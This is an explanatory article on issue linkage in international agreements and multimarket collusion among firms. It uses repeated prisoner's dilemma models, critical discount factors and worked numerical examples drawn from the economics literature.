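# Issue linkage as a source of enforcement across separate agreements

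## What is issue linkage, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Issue linkage means making conduct or benefits in one area depend on conduct in another. The European Union, for example, charges reduced tariffs on goods from many developing countries, and it can withdraw the reductions from a country that violates the International Labour Organization's conventions on forced labour, as Conconi (2018) describes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*. A government that would gain by ignoring the conventions then risks losing the reduced tariffs. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied linkage in treaties between states, though part of the theory comes from work on firms that compete with each other in several markets.

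Issue linkage is meant to solve an enforcement problem. Governments can't enforce treaties the way firms can enforce contracts in court. A government whose partner breaks a treaty can complain, and sometimes win a ruling, but no higher authority can make the partner comply. Compliance therefore depends on the partner's own interest. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) explains that each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

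### Two agreements and no court

Two imaginary neighbouring countries trade with each other and fish the same sea. One agreement keeps their tariffs on each other's goods low, and another holds each country's fishing fleet to a quota. A surprise tariff would bring in little, and both economies depend heavily on the trade, so the tariff agreement is easy to keep. The fishing agreement is hard to keep because a season of overfishing would bring in a great deal, and the quota, though worth having, is worth less per year than the trade.

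Game theorists model each agreement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period each country keeps the agreement or breaks it, without first seeing what the other does, and it receives one of four payoffs:

- T, the temptation, if it breaks the agreement while the other keeps it
- R, the reward, if both keep it
- P, the punishment, if both break it
- S, the sucker's payoff, if it keeps the agreement while the other breaks it

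The order is T > R > P > S. If the two countries met only once, each would do better by breaking the agreement whatever the other did, and both would end up with P although both prefer R.

Repetition gives each of them something to threaten with. The simplest threat is the grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone cheats and never cooperates again. How heavily it weighs depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. A country that keeps the agreement for good, with a partner that does the same, receives

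R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If it cheats now, it receives T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a country gains in the one period in which it gets away with cheating. The denominator is that same gain plus R − P, the amount the punishment takes away in each later period. So the agreement holds if the parties care enough about the future for a lasting loss to outweigh a passing gain. The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which cooperation can last. S does not appear in it, because the question is whether to cheat a partner who is cooperating. (S matters to a more nervous question, whether to be the one who trusts first.)

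The same condition, written as a comparison of sums, is the incentive constraint:

[δ/(1 − δ)] × (R − P) ≥ T − R.

On the left stands the present value of everything the punishment takes away, on the right the immediate gain from cheating. The difference between the two sides is the slack. With invented payoffs, the two neighbours' agreements look like this:

| | Tariffs (easy issue) | Fishing (hard issue) |
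|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 7, 4, 2, 0 |
| Gain from cheating, T − R | 1 | 3 |
| Loss in each later period, R − P | 3 | 2 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Slack when δ = 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

At δ = 0.5, the tariff agreement holds with 2 units to spare, while the fishing agreement fails because it is 1 unit short. Enforcement linkage tries to use the tariff agreement's surplus. If a country that overfished also lost its low tariffs, the spare units might cover the missing one.

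Experimenters have built pairs of games with this pattern. In *Multigame Contact*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024) had each subject play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a fixed continuation probability serving as δ. The online appendix gives critical discount factors of 0.11 for the easy game and 0.52 for the hard one. With a continuation probability of 0.5 and a different partner in each game, cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in the easy game but not in the hard one, where 0.5 is just below the threshold.

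It may seem odd to give a government a δ of 0.5, as if next year counted for half of this one. But a period in the model need not be a year. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derived the condition in continuous time, with a cheat that enjoys its temptation payoff for as long as the other side needs to notice and respond. In the symbols used here, his condition for each party is

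rΔ ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)],

where r is the rate at which the party discounts the future and Δ is the detection lag. This is the earlier formula with δ = e^(−rΔ). A government that discounts at 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.9 if cheating comes to light within a year, and of about 0.5 if it takes seven. Better monitoring thus helps an agreement in the same way as more patience does. Fearon also found that lopsided terms are harder to enforce between states of equal power, since the party with the worse half has more reason to cheat.

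He used the grim trigger for convenience, but it is also the harshest response a partner can make within a single agreement of this kind. In one of his examples, a state that shoots down another's spy satellites can expect to lose its own. If even permanent retaliation is too weak to deter a violation, no milder response on the same issue will deter it either, and the parties have to look for another issue on which a violator would have something to lose.

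### Three kinds of linkage

People use "linkage" for several arrangements that work quite differently. The economist Giovanni Maggi sorted them in 2016 into three kinds, which Conconi sets out with cases from trade policy:

- **Enforcement linkage** means punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on others, as the EU may do when it answers forced labour with the loss of tariff preferences.
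- **Negotiation linkage** means bargaining over several issues in one package. In the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, governments had to accept most of the agreements as a whole, including those on investment and intellectual property.
- **Participation linkage** means making the benefits of one agreement depend on joining another, as in the proposal by the economist Scott Barrett for trade sanctions against countries that stay out of an environmental treaty.

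Negotiation linkage is the oldest of these ideas in the literature, and it is easy to confuse with enforcement. Tollison and Willett (1979) applied the economics of exchange to it in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. Suppose that country A would gain 5 from a deal on one issue and lose 2 from a deal on another, while country B would lose 2 from the first and gain 5 from the second. If the deals are negotiated separately, B refuses the first and A refuses the second. A could buy B's consent to the first deal for any sum between 2 and 5, but governments rarely pay each other cash for concessions. Putting both issues into one package compensates each country for its loss without a cash payment, so each comes out 3 ahead and both sign.

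Adding issues does not always help a negotiation. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) used a range of international cases to show that adding an issue can create or enlarge the set of deals that all sides prefer to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy that set, or benefit only the stronger party. Talks on more issues are also slower and costlier, which Conconi gives as one reason governments do not negotiate everything at once.

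All this concerns whether the parties will sign. The two fishing neighbours each get 4 when both respect the quota and 2 when neither does, so they would sign without compensation, but they would then overfish next season. A and B need their package to get them to sign, but once it is in force, A would like to keep gaining 5 on the first issue and stop giving up 2 on the second. Only the prospect of losing its gain on the first issue keeps A complying on the second. That prospect is enforcement linkage, which a package deal may or may not include.

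Many package deals contain less enforcement linkage than their length suggests. Conconi reports a comparison of 14 EU and 14 American trade agreements by Henrik Horn and colleagues (2010). The EU agreements had almost four times as many provisions on matters outside the WTO's mandate, such as labour and environmental standards, but many of their obligations were not legally enforceable. Counting the topics in a treaty therefore measures negotiation linkage but reveals little about what would happen after a breach.

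Conditions that make a deal easier to enforce can also make it harder to reach. Fearon modelled cooperation as a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase. The more the two states value the future, the easier it is to enforce whatever they agree on. But each state also gains more from securing the better of two possible deals, because it would enjoy that deal for longer, so both hold out longer before conceding. Fearon also noted that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse, so existing agreements come disproportionately from problems where enforcement already looked manageable.

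Participation linkage deals with a third obstacle. A country that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from the climate its members protect, so it may decline to join even when the treaty would leave it better off than no treaty at all. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2003) distinguish two conditions a coalition must meet. It must be profitable, meaning that each member does better than if no coalition had formed, and stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving while the rest carry on. The usual remedy for instability is to tie the public good to a benefit that members can deny to outsiders, such as joint research. Carraro and Marchiori take seriously the risk that this may bring more countries into the environmental agreement but leave fewer in the research agreement than would have joined it on its own.

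### Linkage agreed in advance and sanctions imposed later

Newspapers may also call it linkage when a government cuts off trade or aid because it objects to another government's conduct. Tollison and Willett observed in 1979 that most publicised proposals for linkage looked like attempts by countries with a strong position on one issue to extend their power to other issues. They wrote partly to show that mutual interest could also motivate linkage.

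Linking agreements in advance differs from imposing a coercive sanction in timing and consent, and both matter for enforcement. Parties that link two agreements in advance know what they will lose under one if they breach the other, so the loss enters the incentive constraint when they decide whether to comply. A coercive sanction comes after the conduct has begun, usually from one side, and its target may never have promised to act differently. Fearon describes the threatened trade wars of the 1990s this way, with one state, typically the United States, threatening new tariffs unless its partners renegotiated the access they gave to its exports. Such threats are a way to bargain for new terms rather than enforce existing ones.

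If linkage threatened in advance works, nobody cheats and no sanctions follow. Sanctions occur only when the threat failed to deter or nobody made one beforehand, so a low success rate for sanctions is weak evidence against linkage. Compliance with a treaty is also weak evidence that linkage works, since the parties might have complied anyway.

Some arrangements fall between the two. The EU publishes the conditions for its tariff preferences and offers extra ones to vulnerable countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring. A beneficiary knows the terms before it decides how to behave. But the EU alone sets those terms and can withdraw the preferences, and the beneficiary has no comparable leverage over the EU.

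### The main doubt

Linking two agreements also means that a breakdown in one can end both. Suppose the fishing neighbours link their agreements and one of them then wrongly concludes that the other has overfished. If the agreements were separate, only the quota would collapse, and each country would drop from 8 units per period to 6. Under linkage, the low tariffs end too, and each country drops to 3.

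Linking issues can do harm even when no one makes a mistake. In *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019) study countries that learn only after signing how well each issue has turned out for them, and that cannot leave one part of a package without leaving all of it. They use the example of Britain's exit from the European Union, where they think Britain would have liked to keep free trade in goods but end the free movement of workers. The all-or-nothing rule discourages exit, as intended. But a country that does badly enough on one issue leaves both, and its partner loses the part that was working. Long, Richardson and Stähler prove that separate agreements are better when uncertainty is large enough.

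The laboratory evidence is similarly mixed. Laferrière and colleagues found that subjects who played both games with the same partner did not cooperate more overall than subjects who had a different partner in each. Subjects with the same partner did often link the games, however. According to the working-paper version, linking helped them cooperate in both games but made them less likely to cooperate in only one.

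## How can joining two agreements make both enforceable?

At δ = 0.5, the two fishing neighbours had 2 units of slack in their tariff agreement and were 1 unit short in their fishing agreement. Economists first worked out when slack in one place can cover a shortfall in another by studying firms. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, looked at multimarket contact, the situation of firms that face the same rivals in several markets, and asked when it helps them keep prices high. Most earlier work had explained high prices by conditions inside an industry, such as the number of sellers or the barriers to entry. Colluding firms have the same problem as governments, since no court will enforce a price-fixing deal. (Their customers would rather it failed, but the algebra is the same.)

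### Adding the two constraints

Suppose each neighbour announces that it will permanently end both agreements if the other breaches either one, on fish or on tariffs. A government that decides to cheat then does best to breach both at once. If it only overfishes, it gains 3 units this period and loses both agreements from the next. If it also imposes a surprise tariff in the same period, it gains 1 more unit and faces no extra punishment, because both agreements are ending anyway.

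That leaves one temptation to deter, the temptation to break both agreements at once. Writing 1 for tariffs and 2 for fishing, each government keeps both agreements if

[δ/(1 − δ)] × [(R₁ − P₁) + (R₂ − P₂)] ≥ (T₁ − R₁) + (T₂ − R₂).

This pooled constraint is the sum of the two separate incentive constraints. At δ = 0.5 the left side is 3 + 2 = 5 and the right side is 1 + 3 = 4, so the linked agreements hold with 1 unit of slack, which is the tariff agreement's slack of 2 minus the fishing agreement's shortfall of 1. Breaking only one agreement doesn't pay either, because it brings the same loss for a smaller gain.

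Solving for δ gives the pooled critical discount factor:

δ ≥ [(T₁ − R₁) + (T₂ − R₂)] / [(T₁ − P₁) + (T₂ − P₂)].

For the neighbours this is 4/9, or about 0.44, whereas the fishing agreement on its own needed 0.60. Overfishing is as profitable as before, and the quota is worth no more. The only change is that a government that overfishes now also loses its low tariffs.

*Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021), the working-paper version of the laboratory study, uses payoffs that show the same effect with a wider gap. In both of its games, each player earns 135 from mutual cooperation and 60 from mutual defection. Cheating a cooperative partner earns 216 in the hard game and 144 in the easy one. So (T − R)/(T − P) is 81/156 in the hard game and 9/84 in the easy one, the 0.52 and 0.11 of the previous section. Pooled, the two games need only (81 + 9)/(156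 + 84) = 90/240 = 0.375.

The slack at several values of δ shows where the help comes from:

| δ | Easy game | Hard game | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | −56 | −40 |
| 0.375 | 36 | −36 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | −6 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 103.5 | 31.5 | 135 |

At δ = 0.5, the slack in the easy game is eleven times the shortfall in the hard game. At δ = 0.6, the hard game's constraint holds without linkage. Linking changes what the players can sustain only when they are patient enough to satisfy the pooled constraint but too impatient to satisfy the hard game's own constraint.

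Even inside that range, the pooled constraint only makes cooperation possible. If each neighbour expects the other to overfish and raise tariffs, neither gains by being the only one to hold back, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) likewise add up firms' estimated incentive constraints to find which prices the firms could sustain. They call the result a potential effect, whether or not the firms actually charge those prices.

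The same reasoning applies to governments with little change. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, joining separable policy issues in one grand agreement helps because it reallocates "slack enforcement power". *Linkage Politics* applies linked punishments to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and also allows the players to differ from issue to issue. A government that breaks a promise to a domestic group might then lose a foreign government's cooperation as well as the group's, and fear of that combined loss can give it a reason to keep its promises to both.

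### Differences between markets

Cooperation can be harder to sustain on one issue than on another even when the temptation to cheat is the same. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, explains Bernheim and Whinston's result with two markets that differ only in their discount factors. In each market, two firms sell identical products at the same constant cost, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns half the monopoly profit. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival earns nearly all of that profit until the rival responds, and then a price war reduces both firms' profits to zero. Setting the monopoly profit at 1 gives T = 1, R = ½ and P = 0, so the critical discount factor is 0.5.

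Thomas gives the other market a discount factor of δ² instead of δ, as if firms could reset their prices there only every other period, so an undercutter would keep the whole market for two periods. Collusion in this slow market requires δ² ≥ ½, or δ ≥ 0.707.

Now let the same two firms meet in both markets. By colluding, each earns ½ + ½ = 1 per period, worth 1/(1 − δ) in all. By undercutting in both at once, a firm earns 1 in the quick market and 1 + δ in the slow one, and nothing afterwards. Collusion holds if

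1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + δ,

which simplifies to δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.618. The victim of a price cut in the slow market can't respond there for two periods, but it can start a price war in the quick market after one.

This only works if the victim notices the cheating. If the price cut in the slow market stayed hidden for two periods, the cheat would wait until the second period to undercut in the quick market as well, and the same arithmetic would give a threshold of about 0.64. Linkage would still help, but by less. The fishing neighbours would be in this position if a season's overfishing came to light only when someone added up the landings, because they could not respond through tariffs until then.

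Markets can also differ in the number of sellers. With three firms sharing a market equally, each earns a third of the profit and could take all of it by undercutting, so collusion needs δ ≥ 2/3. Suppose two of the three also share a second market that the third firm isn't in. They can accept smaller shares of the three-firm market, leaving the third firm 1 − δ, which is just enough to remove its gain from undercutting, and splitting the remaining δ equally. Each of the two then earns (1 + δ)/2 per period across both markets and could take 2 by cheating in both, so they cooperate if δ ≥ 0.6. For δ between 0.6 and 2/3, slack from the second market therefore helps sustain collusion in the three-firm market.

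### When linking adds nothing

Linking agreements raises the gain from cheating as well as the loss from punishment, so higher stakes alone don't explain why linking helps. In his lecture notes, Sørgard considers firms that meet in K identical markets and respond to a breach in any one by punishing it in all of them. The gain from cheating and the loss from punishment are both K times as large, so K cancels. Bernheim and Whinston called this the irrelevance result. Two copies of the fishing agreement have a combined gain from cheating of 6 and a combined loss of 4 in each later period, so the critical discount factor is 6/10, the same 0.60 as for one copy.

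Linking to a larger agreement doesn't help either if its payoffs are only scaled up. If every payoff in the second agreement is ten times that in the fishing agreement, cheating on it gains 30 and then loses 20 in each later period. The pooled threshold is 33/55, which is again 0.60. *Linking of Repeated Games* (Folmer and von Mouche, 2007) proves that, for very patient players, linking two issues makes no new outcomes sustainable if each player's payoffs on one are a fixed positive multiple of that player's payoffs on the other.

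A valuable agreement must have slack to help enforce another one. A huge trade agreement has no slack if the parties are barely willing to keep it, so a modest one that nobody is tempted to break may have more.

The irrelevance result assumes that payoffs are additive, so the outcome on one issue does not change the value of the other, and that each party can see what the other does. Thomas cites work by Gertner and McCutcheon (1994) in which linking identical markets does help where hidden shifts in demand can look like cheating by a rival. When both assumptions hold, linkage can help only if the issues or the parties differ from each other.

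### Differences between the parties

In the neighbours' case both countries had the same payoffs, so one pooled constraint covered both. In general each party has its own pooled constraint. A country's slack on tariffs can offset its own temptation to overfish, but not its partner's. If one country has slack on both issues and the other falls short on both, linking the issues leaves the second country as ready to cheat as before.

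Linking two agreements is promising when each party has more than enough reason to comply on the issue where the other is tempted to cheat. Eizenberg and colleagues call this condition "symmetric positioning", meaning that one firm can commit to higher prices than its rival in one market, and the rival can commit to higher prices in the other. They applied the idea to packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, two food categories led by the same two firms, and found that the potential effect of multimarket contact was small. They think one likely reason is that the firms did not each have the stronger brand in a different category.

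Folmer and von Mouche give an example in which the crosswise pattern not only transfers slack but also raises both players' payoffs. Players A and B have two prisoner's dilemmas. In the first, mutual cooperation pays A 2 and B 1, a total of 3. If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 5 and B gets −1, a total of 4. B would not accept −1 every period, because it can get 0 by defecting. The second game is the same with the roles reversed. If the players link the games, A can defect in the first while B defects in the second, and each receives 5 − 1 = 4 per period, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation in both.

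The swap is also much easier to enforce than mutual cooperation. A player who stops giving way gains 1 once and loses 4 in every later period, so the swap requires a δ of at least 0.2. Mutual cooperation requires at least 0.6 in either game alone, or 4/7 (about 0.57) in both games with linked punishments. Folmer and von Mouche prove a general version for games with "compensating asymmetries of exactly the same magnitude", meaning identical games with the players' positions reversed.

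Among firms, this pattern is called spheres of influence. Each firm holds back in the market where its rival is stronger and expects the same in return. Sorenson (2007), in *Credible collusion in multimarket oligopoly*, traces this outcome to each firm having an advantage in a different market. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, describe a South Australian case in which two newspaper publishers served different towns along the Murray River. When one publisher, Waikerie, began selling papers and advertising in Mannum, the other, Rural Press, drafted a letter warning that it might expand into places it had not traditionally served. Waikerie promptly left Mannum. The Australian courts found that the two had made an anti-competitive agreement and fined both.

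Byford and Gans work out when two such firms will keep out of each other's territory. Suppose each firm has a home market worth 100 per period as a monopoly, each earns 20 in any market they share, and entry is free. A firm that invades earns 100 + 20 for one period. The rival then invades in return, and each earns 20 + 20 from then on. Hence T = 120, R = 100 and P = 40, and the firms stay apart if δ ≥ 20/80 = 0.25. If fiercer competition cut each firm's earnings in a shared market to 5, the threshold would drop to 5/95, about 0.05. Fiercer competition makes it easier for the firms to stay apart because it reduces both the gain from invading and the profits after retaliation.

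Linking markets may not help firms collude even when they have reciprocal cost advantages. Bernheim and Whinston had assumed that firms set prices at the same time. Luo (2025) returned to their case of reciprocal cost advantages but let one firm move first and the other respond (Stackelberg competition). Multimarket contact then made collusion no easier to sustain than in a single market.

### Exchanging one-sided favours

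The package deal between countries A and B in the previous section is the extreme crosswise case. Each country can do a favour that lowers its own payoff by 2 per period and raises the other's by 5. Neither favour can last on its own, however much the parties value the future. If A does its favour and B does nothing, A gets −2 every period and could get 0 by stopping. B can't threaten A on this issue, because the worst B could do is refuse the favour, which would also give A 0. A higher δ makes the arrangement worse for A because it gives future losses more weight.

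If they exchange the favours, each country receives 5 − 2 = 3 per period. A country that withholds its own favour while still getting the other's receives 5 once and 0 from then on. So T = 5, R = 3 and P = 0, and the exchange holds if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4.

Linking the two favours creates an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which moderately patient parties can cooperate, even though neither favour could be sustained separately however patient they were. In general, the minimum δ each party needs is the cost of the favour it gives divided by the value of the favour it gets. If B's favour cost 4 instead of 2, A would still need a δ of only 0.4, but B would need 0.8. Parties with a δ of 0.6 could not sustain that exchange, although it would make both better off.

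This case comes from Folmer and his co-authors (1993) and from Cesar and de Zeeuw's *Issue linkage in global environmental problems* (1996). Carraro and Marchiori say that these works introduced linkage into the economics of environmental agreements to address asymmetries among countries. Such asymmetries are common, as when a downstream country wants a cleaner river but the upstream country would pay for the cleaning and get little from it. The upstream country's promise can hold only if the downstream country can offer something else in return and can withdraw it.

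A and B have no separate agreement to lose by linking their favours, because neither favour would survive without the other. The fishing neighbours, however, could lose a tariff agreement that would have survived on its own.

### Linking when the parties are too impatient

The pooled critical discount factor is a weighted average of the two separate ones, so it always falls between them. Linking therefore makes cooperation on the hard issue easier to sustain, but players need more patience to sustain the linked pair than the easy issue alone. In the laboratory games, cooperation can be sustained in the easy game at discount factors of 0.11 or higher, and in the linked pair at 0.38 or higher. Between those two values, linking destroys cooperation that the players could otherwise have kept, which Montez and colleagues remark a casual reader of the literature might miss.

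If δ = 0.25 and the games are kept separate, the easy game has a slack of 16, so the players can cooperate in it and give up on the hard one. Each then receives 135 + 60 = 195 per round. If the players instead link the games, so that a breach in either ends cooperation in both, cheating in both gains 90 at once, while the punishment has a present value of only 50. Each player's best response is to cheat in both games immediately, and after the first round each receives 60 + 60 = 120 per round. At this δ, linkage can't sustain cooperation in the hard game, and it also ends cooperation in the easy one.

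The fishing neighbours run the same risk for any δ between 0.25 and 0.44. At 0.4, the tariff agreement would hold by itself with 1 unit to spare. It fails when linked to the quota, because breaking both agreements gains 4 units and the punishment takes away only about 3.3. The neighbours would do better to drop the quota and keep the tariff agreement.

Montez and colleagues also found that changing the order of moves can avoid this problem. Suppose the players finish the hard game in each round and see the result before they play the easy one. A player who cheats in the hard game gains 81 but immediately loses 75 in the easy game, which removes most of the temptation. The player could wait and cheat in the easy game instead, but that gains only 9 and puts both games at risk from the next round on. Cooperation in both games then holds when δ is at least about 0.06, below even the 0.11 that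 the easy game needs by itself, and linking no longer does harm at any δ. The neighbours could apply this by counting the year's catch before setting the year's tariffs, which would lower their threshold for keeping both agreements from 0.44 to about 0.17.

Many pairs of issues don't allow this, because both sides act on both issues all the time. Such parties have to judge accurately how patient they are. With the laboratory payoffs and simultaneous moves, players with a δ of 0.40 can keep both agreements by linking them, but players with a δ of 0.35 who link them lose both, when they could have kept the easy one. The pooled constraint also has to hold for each party separately, so a patient government that proposes the link needs to know how much its partner cares about the future.

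## Does linkage create enforcement or only move it from one issue to another?

Linking the fishing neighbours' two agreements moved enforcement from tariffs to fishing without adding any. Critics of linkage in trade policy worry about this shift because the threat of losing trade concessions may no longer be strong enough to keep tariffs low if it also has to support an environmental agreement.

In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) asked when governments can avoid strengthening cooperation on one issue at the expense of another. In his terms, linkage reallocates enforcement if it involves this trade-off, and creates enforcement if it makes more cooperation feasible on both issues. The difference matters because reallocation can benefit people who want cleaner air while raising import prices for others.

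### Tariffs and environmental taxes

In Limão's model, two countries trade two goods, each importing one. Each government sets a tariff on its import and an environmental tax on home production of the same good, which pollutes. Without an agreement, both governments set tariffs too high, because a large importer can use a tariff to push down the price foreign exporters receive. They also set the environmental tax too low, because each ignores the harm its pollution does abroad.

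In Limão's model, a government responds to a breach with permanent retaliation, using both policies if the agreements are linked and only the breached policy if they are not. The model assumes that governments are patient enough to cooperate somewhat but too impatient to sustain the ideal policies, so the incentive constraints limit how far tariffs can fall and environmental taxes can rise.

Unlike the fishing neighbours, these governments can settle for partial cooperation, so linkage never makes them jointly worse off. Any policies they could enforce separately remain enforceable, because a government could cheat on both policies at once even without linkage, and linked punishments are at least as harsh as separate ones. If the governments were too impatient for full cooperation on the hard issue, they would agree to less cooperation on it instead of losing both agreements.

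Linkage may still reduce governments' cooperation on the issue that is easier to enforce. Limão proves that linking two policies moves enforcement from one to the other if one is easier to enforce and the two are independent, meaning that changing one does not affect what a government gains from changing the other. Car tariffs and whaling rules are independent in this sense.

An example with invented payoffs shows how this happens. Let x be the level of cooperation on tariffs, from 0 (none) to 1 (free trade), and let y be the level of cooperation on environmental taxes, also from 0 to 1. Each period, tariff cooperation is worth 2x − x² to each government, and environmental cooperation is worth 2y − y². A government that cheats gains x² on tariffs or 3y² on environmental taxes. At δ = 0.5, the future loss from punishment equals one period's value of cooperation, so separate agreements can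 sustain free trade (x = 1) but only y = 0.5, for a total value of 1.75 per period.

Under linkage, the governments face only the pooled constraint:

x² + 3y² ≤ (2x − x²) + (2y − y²).

The best policies that satisfy it are about x = 0.83 and y = 0.62, worth about 1.82 in total. The governments do better overall but give up some free trade. Near x = 1, the value of tariff cooperation is flat at its peak, so reducing x slightly barely lowers that value but noticeably reduces the temptation to cheat. This lets the governments raise environmental taxes, which are still well below their ideal level.

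If environmental taxes were the easier policy to enforce, they would fall and tariffs would fall too. Limão thinks tariffs are usually easier, because governments can deny tariff concessions to outsiders but not the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. His result therefore supports the critics where the policies are independent. Consumers of imported goods would pay for both the higher tariff and the higher environmental tax.

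### When policies are complements

Linkage can create enforcement when the linked policies are closely tied, as trade is to many of the issues that governments want to link to it. For example, a tariff on cars and an emissions standard for carmakers both affect the price of cars, so a sensible government would consider them together even without an agreement.

Limão's condition is called supermodularity. A government's payoff is supermodular in two policies if raising one makes it more worthwhile to raise the other. Economists also call such policies strategic complements.

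Suppose an agreement requires a low tariff and a high environmental tax, and a government gets 10 if it complies. If it cheats on only one policy, by raising the tariff or cutting the tax, it gets 13. If the policies are independent, it gets 16 by doing both, a gain of 6. If they are complementary, it gets less, say 15, because raising the tariff benefits it less when the tax is low. Linked punishments then have to deter a gain of 5 instead of 6.

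In Limão's model, a tariff expands home production of the protected good. This creates more pollution to prevent and more output to tax, so a government that has raised its tariff has less reason to cut its environmental tax.

The effect of linkage on enforcement also depends on whether losing cooperation on both issues together hurts a country more than the sum of losing each alone. A country that loses both faces a high foreign tariff and a low foreign environmental tax. The tariff expands polluting production abroad. If each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, the country now needs the foreign tax more than before, which makes the combined loss larger than the sum. Export prices have the opposite effect. A foreign environmental tax helps the country export more, but those exports are worth less once the foreign tariff has pushed down their price, so losing the tax hurts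 less.

Limão derives three conditions for both pairs of policies, the country's own and its partner's, to be complements:

- **The harm crosses borders.** If pollution stays where it is produced, only the price effect remains, and it makes the partner's policies substitutes.
- **Governments give the harm enough weight.** Otherwise the price effect outweighs the pollution effect. Limão infers that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries, which may give environmental damage less weight.
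- **Import-competing lobbies are not powerful.** An environmental tax falls on more output once a tariff has expanded home production. A government that strongly favours those producers will then be more eager to cut the tax, which makes cheating on both policies more attractive.

Limão suggests that people's distress at child labour abroad could play the same role as pollution that crosses a border. But it is hard to observe how much weight a government gives to such harm or to its lobbies, and he says each case needs to be examined separately. His proof is also narrower than the intuition. It holds if a country's own policies are independent or only mildly complementary and its partner's are strictly complementary, but it requires a further condition if the country's own policies are strongly complementary.

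In *Trade and Domestic Policy Linkage in International Agreements*, Ederington (2002) argues that linking trade to domestic policy may bring smaller benefits than commonly thought. According to Conconi, Ederington considers pollution that stays within a country, so governments harm each other only through prices. Linked enforcement then brings no benefit if the punishment is a permanent return to uncooperative policies. This fits Limão's first condition. According to Limão, linkage also added nothing in related work by Ederington from 1998, because the tariff was already the most effective instrument for the price problem.

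### When a second gain is worth less than the first

Linkage can also create enforcement when the issues have no practical connection. In *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, Spagnolo (1999) considers firms whose utility is a strictly concave function of total profit, meaning that they value an extra unit of profit less when their total profit is high. For these firms, Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result does not apply, and linking identical markets makes collusion easier.

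In two identical prisoner's dilemmas with R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the critical discount factor is 0.5 with or without linkage if players care only about the sum of their payoffs. Suppose instead that each player's utility is the square root of the total payoff. In separate games, a player who cheats in one can expect to keep earning 3 in the other. In linked games, a player who cheats does so in both and faces punishment in both.

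| Utility per period | Separate games | Linked games |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | √(3 + 3) = 2.45 | √(3 + 3) = 2.45 |
| Cheating | √(5 + 3) = 2.83 | √(5 + 5) = 3.16 |
| During punishment | √(1 + 3) = 2.00 | √(1 + 1) = 1.41 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Cheating in one game adds 0.38 to a player's utility, and also cheating in the second adds only another 0.33. By contrast, losing cooperation in one game reduces utility by 0.45 per period, and losing it in the second reduces it by another 0.59, because the player is already doing badly.

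A player with only one of these games and no other income would also need a δ of 0.41. Adding a second, separate game raises the threshold to 0.46 because its payoff cushions the player against punishment in the first, and linking the games removes that cushion. Spagnolo credits Bernheim with this interpretation, in which a firm becomes harder to discipline when it expands into unconnected markets, and multimarket contact reverses this effect.

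Linkage can sustain two agreements that would both fail separately. If cooperation has already broken down in one game, sustaining it in the other requires a δ of about 0.43. Players with a δ of 0.42 therefore can't sustain cooperation in either game alone, but they can sustain it in both by linking them. Neither game has any slack to transfer, so linkage must have created the enforcement. Spagnolo calls this "increasing returns" in collusion and finds it for the most commonly used utility functions, provided the markets are similar enough.

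His evidence that firms behave this way comes from their managers. Firms often adjust accounts and production to smooth reported profits, and spend heavily to hedge risks. Capped bonuses help explain the smoothing, since a manager gains nothing from profits above the cap but may lose a bonus in a bad year. Costly borrowing and uneven taxes can have similar effects. None of this shows that governments have the same preferences across treaties. The benefit is also modest in the square-root example.

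### Substitutes, complements and separate agencies

Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (2001) applies the argument to governments. If issues are separable, meaning the payoff on one doesn't affect how much a government values the other, linkage only moves slack from one issue to the other. If they are substitutes, meaning that doing well on one makes the other matter less, linkage also creates enforcement. The issues in the square-root example are substitutes.

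Spagnolo's result is compatible with Limão's, even though Spagnolo needs substitutes and Limão needs complements, because Spagnolo applies the terms to payoffs and Limão applies them to policies. A government that cheats on both issues raises both payoffs in Spagnolo's model, while in Limão's it raises its tariff and lowers its environmental tax. If Limão's second policy were a tax cut instead of a tax, the two policies would be substitutes, because a government that already had the higher tariff would gain less from the tax cut. In both models, a government gains less from cheating on both issues than the sum of its gains from cheating on each alone, and it loses at least as much when cooperation ends on both as the sum of its separate losses.

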